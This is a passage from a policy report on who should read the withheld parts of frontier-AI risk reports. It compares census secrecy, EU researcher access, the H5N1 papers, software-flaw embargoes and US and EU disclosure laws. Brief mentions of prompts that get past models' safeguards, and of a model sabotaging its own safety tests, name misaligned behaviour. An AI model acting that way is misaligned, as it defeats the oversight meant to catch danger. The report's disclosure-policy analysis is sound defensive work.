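Researchers who pass vetting take an oath of secrecy and receive "Special Sworn Status". FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) requires them to work on terminals without hard drives, while the data stay on the Bureau's servers. They can't use the internet, bring in a laptop or take out handwritten notes. They also can't let in a fellow researcher who has forgotten a badge, or discuss unreleased results outside a secure Bureau facility, even with their own teammates.

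Researchers can take nothing out of the room until officials have checked it, which usually takes about six weeks. The officials look for results that could identify someone, such as an average based on too few firms. The published paper carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so the Bureau can release a conclusion without endorsing it. But it will not release results that fall outside the approved project, and a researcher who finds something unexpected may need new permission to pursue it.

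The oath lasts for life. Anyone who discloses confidential data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Bureau's employees face the same penalties.

### Vetted researchers in the European Union

The Census Bureau decides who may see its own data, but the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, takes that decision away from the company that holds the data. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, public health or public security.

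The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide the data and sets the conditions of access, which may include keeping the data inside a secure computing environment.

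The platform can ask for changes, but commercial sensitivity is normally a reason to tighten the conditions of access rather than refuse it. An equivalent rule for AI risk reports would prevent a developer from keeping a trade secret from every outside reviewer merely because it was valuable.

The scheme has produced very little so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a conference speaker said in September that regulators had not yet approved any application for unpublished data.

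In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their group at two Dutch universities, one of the first to apply, asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The Irish regulator found that they had failed five of seven conditions. They could not prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

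Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start. Large universities can provide this help more easily than small ones. They also expected problems with peer review, because referees could not see the data behind a paper.

The law will soon apply to an AI developer. At the end of August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Researchers could then request unpublished data about the risks ChatGPT poses as a service in the EU. They would have a much weaker case for requesting a report on a model that OpenAI uses only internally, because the law covers the service and not everything the company builds.

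### What would carry over to AI risk reports?

The secure room would be the easiest part to copy. A government laboratory could keep the full version on its own server and let readers see it only on the laboratory's terminals. This would do more to stop readers from stealing files than from remembering what they read. A census file is too long to memorise, but a reader could easily remember a one-sentence trick for getting past a safeguard. For that kind of material, the choice of reader and the penalty for leaking matter more than the room.

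The output check would need more changes. Census officials can count the firms behind an average, but judging whether a paragraph about a pathogen would help a terrorist requires expertise, so the checkers would need to be specialists who do not work for the developer. They should also let reviewers report problems outside the approved project, because an unexpected flaw may be the most useful thing a reviewer finds. The check would also need to be faster, since six weeks is tolerable for a journal article but far too long for a warning about a model due for release next week.

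Researchers also need to know what they can ask for. The EU requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data for this purpose, although Bruns's notes describe the existing ones as superficial. The equivalent for a risk report would be a public list of redactions, with the subject of each and the reason for it. Anthropic's "[Appendix redacted]" gives neither, so a researcher would have no basis for an application.

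It would be a mistake to apply the US Census Bureau's confidentiality rule to risk reports. The Bureau forbids the use of its data for regulation or law enforcement, which encourages people and firms to answer its surveys honestly. The same rule would stop a reviewer from telling a regulator that a developer had understated a danger.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Time before reading starts | Open to foreigners? | Freedom to publish | Sanction for a breach |
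|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Several months for Secret; six months to over a year for Top Secret with compartmented information | No, apart from limited exceptions | Low: the duty has no fixed end, and many readers must submit later writing for review | Loss of clearance; up to ten years in prison |
| NDA | Days or weeks | Yes, unless export controls apply | Depends on the contract | Lawsuit; loss of future access; prosecution for trade secret theft |
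| US sworn status | About six months or more | Yes, after three years' residence | Good for approved projects, after a check of about six weeks | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| EU vetted researcher | 80 working days for a decision, then time to arrange access; no approvals reported by September 2026 | Yes, wherever they live | High: researchers must publish their results | Loss of access; liability under contract and data protection law |

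In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a Canadian virologist who moved to an American university a year ago to check the biology chapter of a risk report. She can't get an ordinary clearance, and she would need two more years of residence for sworn status. The EU scheme probably wouldn't cover the chapter. She could start next week under an NDA if nothing in the chapter needs an export licence. But if she leaked it, the developer could do little except sue her, which would not undo the harm.

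The NDA is adequate for trade secrets, because the developer suffers most of the loss from a leak and can claim at least some of it back. For the virologist's chapter, the developer should add a background check and a secure room, neither of which requires a new law. Criminal penalties like those for sworn researchers would require legislation, which could drop the residence rule and should give readers a right to report serious dangers to a regulator.

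## What happened when biology and software security used restricted lists?

Biologists and software companies have also had findings that some people needed and others could abuse. In 2011 a US government board wanted two bird flu papers published in shortened form, with the full text reserved for selected readers, but the scheme never started. Software companies routinely warn each other about security flaws before they tell the public, and two well-known cases led to complaints about who got the early warning.

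### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

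US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research open to misuse, what the journals should do. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could only make recommendations because it had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the security risk. It wanted the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

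Certain authorised researchers would still have received everything. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said the board did not intend to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need to know, or to let the US dominate a global issue. The restricted tier would therefore have included scientists and health officials in many countries, but nobody ever drew up the list. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "there wasn't a good international mechanism for forwarding the details" and that no agency was willing to take on the job. The job would have meant deciding which laboratories qualified, sending them the text securely and taking the blame for a leak.

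There were also legal obstacles, probably including export controls. US export rules generally exempt research intended for publication. A methods section that researchers had agreed to withhold could lose the exemption, so a flu laboratory abroad might have needed a licence to receive it. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April 2012.

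Foreign scientists and health officials had good reasons to object to the redactions. Countries where H5N1 was circulating might have used the details to check viruses in local birds for dangerous mutations. On 30 December 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic influenza, as the National Academies' *Official Statements* records. Under that framework, countries share flu viruses and in return get better access to vaccines and other benefits. A country that had supplied samples could reasonably feel cheated if the US then withheld what scientists had learned from such viruses.

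After a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that in March the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some further scientific clarifications.

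The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would see the US as withholding information that could protect health, and would cooperate less. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper was immediately useful for causing harm. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

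The new data and the lack of a distribution scheme probably both contributed to the reversal, but it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The official findings rest mainly on the new data, while Berns said redaction had proved unworkable. The board clearly considered the general problem unsolved, because it urged the government to develop, "in an expeditious manner", a secure way of sharing sensitive findings. It expected more results soon that only selected readers should see.

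The lesson for AI developers and governments is to set up the restricted tier before there is a finding to restrict. The scientists and journals in the H5N1 case wanted to publish, so when the restricted scheme failed, everyone got the details. AI developers usually don't want to publish their worst findings, so those findings will probably stay inside the company unless someone has arranged for outsiders to read them.

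### Spectre and Meltdown

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer prepares a fix during an agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, and then the flaw and the fix become public together. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that this process works well for one researcher and one company, but that nobody had solved the problem of coordinating many companies. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle such disclosures.

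Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in several companies' processors that could let an attacker read passwords or encryption keys in a computer's memory. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the chipmakers about them in June 2017. The team usually allows 90 days for repairs before it publishes a flaw, but it extended this embargo to 9 January 2018. The news leaked, and the flaws became public on 3 January.

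Until then, the companies mostly chose whom to tell based on who could help with the repair. Arm licenses processor designs to other companies. Kim (2018) explained in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* that within ten days Arm informed the partners that develop their own processors from its architecture, because only they could check those processors. In January 2018, Arm told the partners that use its finished designs and gave them the repair. Intel told some computer makers and cloud companies, which had to agree to keep the information confidential.

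Some of these customers were Chinese. The Wall Street Journal named Lenovo and Alibaba, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). In letters to the companies that February, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) complained that "a handful of Chinese customers" had received early notice but the US government had not. The committee's chairman, John Thune, also named Huawei in his opening statement to the hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities" (2018) that July. Only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public.

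Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reported that witnesses at the hearing thought the Chinese companies had probably passed the information to their government. That inference was reasonable, but the Journal found no evidence that anyone had misused the information, according to ChannelNews' *Intel Warned Chinese Businesses of Chip Flaw Before US Govt*. Manion told the senators it would be "practically quite difficult" to avoid notifying foreign organisations. Thune also conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary".

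The omission of US-CERT, the government team that issued public warnings about computer security, is harder to excuse. CyberScoop reported that Intel declined to testify at the Senate hearing, but the company had already answered questions from a House committee. In that reply, Intel (2018) wrote that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January. It thought the risk to most industrial control systems was low. It also argued that telling the operators of critical infrastructure earlier would not have produced repairs any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

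Intel's rule resembles the Frontier Model Forum's test of whether information is "decision relevant", but Intel's rule counted too few kinds of decisions. US-CERT had to advise hospitals and power companies on what to do about the flaws, even though it could not redesign a processor. The advice mattered because many of the updates had bad side effects. Some made Intel systems unstable or stopped AMD machines from starting. One early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion advised operators of safety-critical systems to test the updates thoroughly before installing them, which is easier with advance notice.

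Manion thought the process had been "reasonably successful", but that the companies had put too much weight on preventing an early leak. CERT/CC usually notifies more organisations than these companies did. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified, and of none by the US government's response teams. Even ten leaks in 20,000 cases would be one per 2,000, which suggests that the 1% chance per reader in the earlier example may be too pessimistic for ordinary flaws. However, most of those cases were much less interesting to spies than Spectre.

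He also asked which governments a company should warn. A Microsoft programme notified approved governments five days before the company published a flaw. Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days before their planned publication, so a warning on that schedule would have arrived a day after the leak.

Arm changed its practice after discussions with Congress. When a fourth variant of the flaws emerged in 2018, it told the US government before publication and brought its chief architect from Britain to brief officials. Intel and the others had followed standard industry practice in 2017, so the problem was the practice. Outsiders had to point this out, and they could do so only because the companies eventually had to answer questions about whom they had told and when.

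### Microsoft's early warnings

Under the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws before its monthly software updates so that they can prepare their products to block attacks. Members sign a contract that forbids them to take part in attacks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement, according to Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012). Other Chinese companies stayed in the programme. By 2025 it had at least a dozen Chinese members, which received information about patches at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

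In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to attack organisations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft attributed at least some of the attacks to Chinese groups, and Beijing denied involvement. Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft had notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released the first fix. Several security experts suspected that a member had leaked or misused the details.

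The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove a leak. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, a Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. The attackers could have learned of it as a result, or they may have found it themselves. The July repair was incomplete, which could explain why later attacks succeeded but not why the first attempts came before the repair. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but in August declined to disclose the investigation's status.

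Microsoft restricted the programme anyway in July, and the news came out on 20 August. The restriction covers members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a company spokesman said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

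China has had such a reporting rule since September 2021. Companies that do business there must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry must share these reports with a national emergency response centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The rule was still in force in 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

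It's unclear whether the rule covers a flaw Microsoft has disclosed to a member in confidence. If it does, a Chinese member can't obey both the law and its NDA. The amount of notice also matters. A member told of a flaw 24 hours before the repair comes out could wait for the repair and still meet the 48-hour deadline. But the first SharePoint notification went out two weeks before the repair, so a member that had to report it would have given the state well over a week's head start.

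Microsoft could justify the restriction without proving a leak, because even an honest member might have to hand the information over to their government. An AI developer should therefore check what a reader's government can demand as well as whether the reader is trustworthy. This applies to every country with such powers. Giving the reader less detail, as Microsoft did, may be enough, though the Chinese members now have less information to help them protect their customers.

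### How well do these cases fit AI?

The software cases are a good model for handling unpatched weaknesses in AI systems. Manion advised first notifying the companies that created the faulty component, then those that build products with it. In rare, serious cases, operators of critical services should also be told before the public. If a tester found a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models, the developers of those models would be told first, then companies whose products run on them. A government security body should be told early enough to prepare its advice, even if it can't repair anything.

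The comparison with software security is weaker once the developer has supposedly fixed the flaw. A software company can often remove the exact error that caused a flaw, but an AI developer may train its model to refuse one prompt and then find that a reworded version works on that model or its successor. The AI developer should therefore test variants of the attack before it publishes the details.

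Even software flaws can remain dangerous after a fix is released. Microsoft reported in *Vulnerability shielding* (November 2026) that 38% of critical exposures remain unpatched for more than five days, while an attacker can build a working attack within hours. Most of the Spectre and Meltdown variants needed new hardware to be fully fixed. Still, Cary and Del Rosso compare software flaws to raspberries because both "go bad fast".

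A finding about what an AI model can do may stay sensitive for much longer than a software flaw, especially if it includes a method for making a pathogen. The H5N1 papers are a better comparison for such findings. But other findings stop being sensitive sooner than a software flaw does. The bare fact that a model can do something is no longer secret once the public can use the model. A description of a monitoring system may become harmless a month later, when the developer replaces the system.

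The leak model earlier in this report did not include time. Suppose instead that each organisation on a list has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any given week, independently of the others. With n organisations and w weeks of secrecy, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999^(n × w)

| Organisations on the list | Period of secrecy | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 weeks | 41% |
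| 100 | 5 weeks | 39% |
| 20 | 5 years | 99% |

The figures are invented, but they show why Manion wanted shorter embargoes for cases involving more organisations. A hundred organisations can keep a secret for five weeks about as reliably as twenty can keep it for six months. Over five years, at least one of the twenty would almost certainly leak it. To keep the five-year risk at the six-month level of 41%, each would have to be ten times less likely to leak in any week. The weekly risk might fall anyway as people lose interest and delete their copies, but a developer shouldn't count on that for a weapon recipe.

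A reader list that is adequate for a software flaw may therefore include far too many people for hazardous biology. Developers should estimate how long each withheld passage will stay sensitive before they decide who gets it, and set a date to review the redaction. Reviewers might decide every time to keep a dangerous method secret, but they would at least have to give a reason.

Intel's rule, like the Forum's test, would also exclude readers whose job is to check a developer's conclusions. There was little need for such readers on the software lists, because Intel's customers only had to install a repair, and nobody relied on them to tell the public whether Intel had described the flaw honestly.

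## Which officials and legislators should see it?

Intel could leave the US government off the list of those it told about Spectre and Meltdown because it had no legal duty to tell anyone. Frontier AI developers have less freedom because California, New York and the European Union each require them to give certain information about risk to a named office. Only the EU's office gets something close to the full version.

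### What the law sends to officials

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

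The office must limit the internal-use summaries to staff with a need to know, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. It may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it will send the governor and legislature an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents.

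The public gets each company's safety framework and, for each new model, a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments. The company may cut trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the uncut text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have gone further on access by letting the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

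Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety framework and a report on each model that could pose a "systemic risk". They may not redact the model report unless national security law requires it.

| Measure | Recipient | What the recipient gets | What the public gets |
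|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework and transparency reports, with cuts |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | Framework and model reports, almost uncut; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk |

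California's office can learn from a summary what a developer concluded about its internal models, but it can't easily check from the summary whether the conclusion is right. The office mostly handles wildfires and earthquakes, so it would be well suited to receive a warning that needs an emergency response, but not to find the flaw in an argument about sabotage.

The schedule is also slow. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer reported every three months, a period that long could begin and end between two summaries. They want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Their template is meant to satisfy all three measures, and it reserves the indicators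 of insider threats mainly for regulators. This restriction is sensible because a dishonest employee could use a published list to avoid suspicion.

### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has no equivalent law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead asks companies to let officials examine powerful models before release. Officials who do this learn of a model's dangers early, as did the UK institute that tested Mythos 5.

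Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* describes how a model is designated a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, which sets the threshold for the designation. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers receive the assessments "as appropriate".

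A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps the developer choose those partners, so it influences which outsiders see the model as well as which officials do.

The order creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, so a company can formally refuse to take part. But developers may not feel very free to refuse after the events of June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. OpenAI avoided such controls, but it made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its GPT-5.6 models, as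 Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported.

The procedure has some large gaps. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might never qualify for review. Theo Bearman, an expert whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, wanted the government to also consider biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities and a model's ability to speed up AI research. He also noted that independent evaluators had no apparent role in the benchmarking. O'Brien wanted the NSA to include models that companies intend to use only internally.

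Reviewers may also need more than the model itself. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says companies could face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Much of this belongs in the full version of a risk report. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting so many sensitive details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

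### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for these reviews, but it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies under review, had reviewed a draft that the public could not see (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

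Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got access, without oversight by Congress. That overstates the formal power in the order, but it is a fair worry about how officials might use the review in practice.

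In its proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require the release of all releasable records by 30 September. It also asked for a "Vaughn index", a list that identifies each withheld record and justifies the withholding. The White House science office soon released 132 pages but redacted nearly everything on them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except evidence that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

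Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September to four kinds of record:

- the framework itself
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse
- the documents identifying the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

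Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and another was a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security. The rest were 27 emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

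The government cited national security as its reason for withholding the framework and the messages about partners. It added that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It withheld the draft order under exemptions that protect advice to the president and communications with lawyers. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

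The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark, because a foreign government could learn from its questions which kinds of attack US officials fear most. There is also a decent argument for withholding the partners' names, because a thief could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to decide where to look for it. But the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them would be much less useful to a thief.

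Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend. FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August the document was apparently unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the earlier description may have been imprecise. Even if it is classified, the government must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Seven pages about a voluntary procedure very likely contain something it can release, such as how a company applies. A judge can read the document privately and decide what must be released.

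The first email is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing trusted partners before they had finished the rules.

### What officials can do with the full version

Officials can still be the right readers for a full risk report even though the framework is secret, because they can do several things that no company or university can. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, recommends that the US government share its intelligence and security expertise with developers and receive sensitive information from them.

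Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because US law treats most information about their design as classified, whoever produces it. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether its model's plausible answer about a weapon is correct. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has the data and specialists to check, and it tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. It can judge those risks fully only if Anthropic also explains what its safeguards would stop.

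Officials also have secure places to read disclosures and legal powers to act on them. If a report describes a model that can break into water companies' control systems, CISA can tell those companies what to fix, the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and a police force can investigate someone who has already used the model in an attack. A nonprofit that discovered the same danger could only warn somebody with these powers.

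Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each agency only the part of the findings it understands, which would require someone to sort them. CSET suggests that a body such as the federal AI testing centre or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive sensitive findings and pass them on. That body would need staff who can recognise both biological and cyber findings.

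The NSA has a conflict of interest when it receives reports of unpatched weaknesses, because it also breaks into foreign systems. The US has an interagency procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for the government's own use. Ideally, a developer should also report a weakness in its safeguards to CISA, which doesn't have this conflict.

CSET also gives strong reasons for publishing even fairly sensitive information. People outside government could help respond to the danger, and excessive secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. Sending the full version to an official is therefore a weak reason to leave information out of the public version.

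### Can the testing centre deliver bad news?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models, is the obvious federal body to see the full version. However, its recent history makes it less convincing as an independent check.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

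On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

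Critics feared that the White House might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could be right, because an official with the president's attention can get a dangerous release delayed but may also face more pressure to declare it safe.

The centre has never had much formal independence under the Commerce Department, since the Commerce Secretary also serves the president. A move to the White House matters mainly because the National Cyber Director's office already holds the customer lists used to choose trusted partners, and it wrote the letter refusing to release the framework. If it also supervises the testers, one office will have a large say in what the government finds, who receives early access and what everyone else learns.

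Neither news report described anyone altering a finding. But with no published research, outsiders have little chance of noticing if someone did. Kolt and colleagues judge independence by whether a body has incentives to respond impartially, and an informal line to the White House makes this harder to establish. That isn't evidence either way about the staff's competence or honesty.

A fairly easy safeguard would be for the centre to send each finished assessment to a congressional committee the same day it goes to the White House, and publish its overall conclusion later. The president could still reject the advice, but if officials quietly rewrote the assessment, the committee would have the original. The developer should also get a copy, so that it can object if the government misdescribes its model.

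### How members of Congress see secrets

Members of the US Congress can hold classified information without a security clearance because they were elected, although the executive branch still largely decides what to show them. House members must take an oath of secrecy before they see any of it. Congressional staff need clearances, like other federal employees who read classified information.

This arrangement works badly for technical subjects. A senator can read in a secure room about a model's ability to sabotage its own safety tests but may not understand it, and the aide who would understand it may have no clearance. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has investigators with clearances who could help if a committee gave them the job. Most are not AI specialists, so Congress would probably have to hire some who are.

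Members of Congress aren't free to repeat whatever they learn, though the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from prosecution for what they say in the course of legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court later ruled that the clause covered the meeting, but not his arrangement with a private publisher. Each chamber can still punish its own members, even by expelling them, and a member who reveals a secret is unlikely to get many more briefings.

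A legislator briefed in confidence may have to choose between staying silent and hinting. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had a secret interpretation of a surveillance law and that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn of it. He could not say what the interpretation was, so his warning gave voters little they could use. The public learned that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the evidence.

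The Senate Intelligence Committee can formally vote to make classified information public, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. In practice, the committee usually negotiates. It voted in April 2014 to release the summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, but the public did not get it until December, after a long argument about redactions. An AI developer can release several new models in eight months, so a disclosure delayed that long may describe an outdated one.

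Members can still act on the secret without revealing it. They can question officials in a closed hearing, increase the testing centre's budget or draft a law to address the danger. The intelligence committees can include directions to agencies in a classified annex to their annual bill. A member who learns that the centre lacks biologists, for example, could get it money to hire them without describing the pathogen it failed to assess.

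It would help if every restricted report came with a few sentences that members could repeat in public after being briefed. These might cover the overall level of risk and whether the withheld evidence supported the developer's public conclusion. Members would then have something accurate to tell voters, and less reason to hint at something worse.

### The senators' requests

On 14 September Senate Democratic Leader Chuck Schumer requested a classified briefing for all senators. It would cover the framework for testing frontier models, restrictions on technology exports to China, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). He wanted to know how the administration assesses severe risks and what safeguards it has. His announcement did not give a date or name the officials who would attend.

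In October two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials asking for answers, rather than a briefing, about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Members of Congress had also been asking since August why the testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News.

It is unclear whether the administration briefed Schumer or answered the October letter, since a classified briefing could have taken place without much publicity. But three weeks after Schumer's request, Gold described the letter as part of a continuing push by Democrats for answers, so those senators evidently did not think they had been told enough. Even a closed briefing would have left the framework unpublished.

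The administration's grounds for refusing Protect Democracy would not settle a dispute with Congress. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, which the Justice Department interprets as a chamber or a committee, not one member acting alone. A committee can also issue a subpoena, though the president may resist it by claiming executive privilege. Schumer led the minority party, which normally can't issue a subpoena without help from the majority. He was entitled to hold the secret because he was an elected member, but he had no reliable way to compel anyone to disclose it to him.

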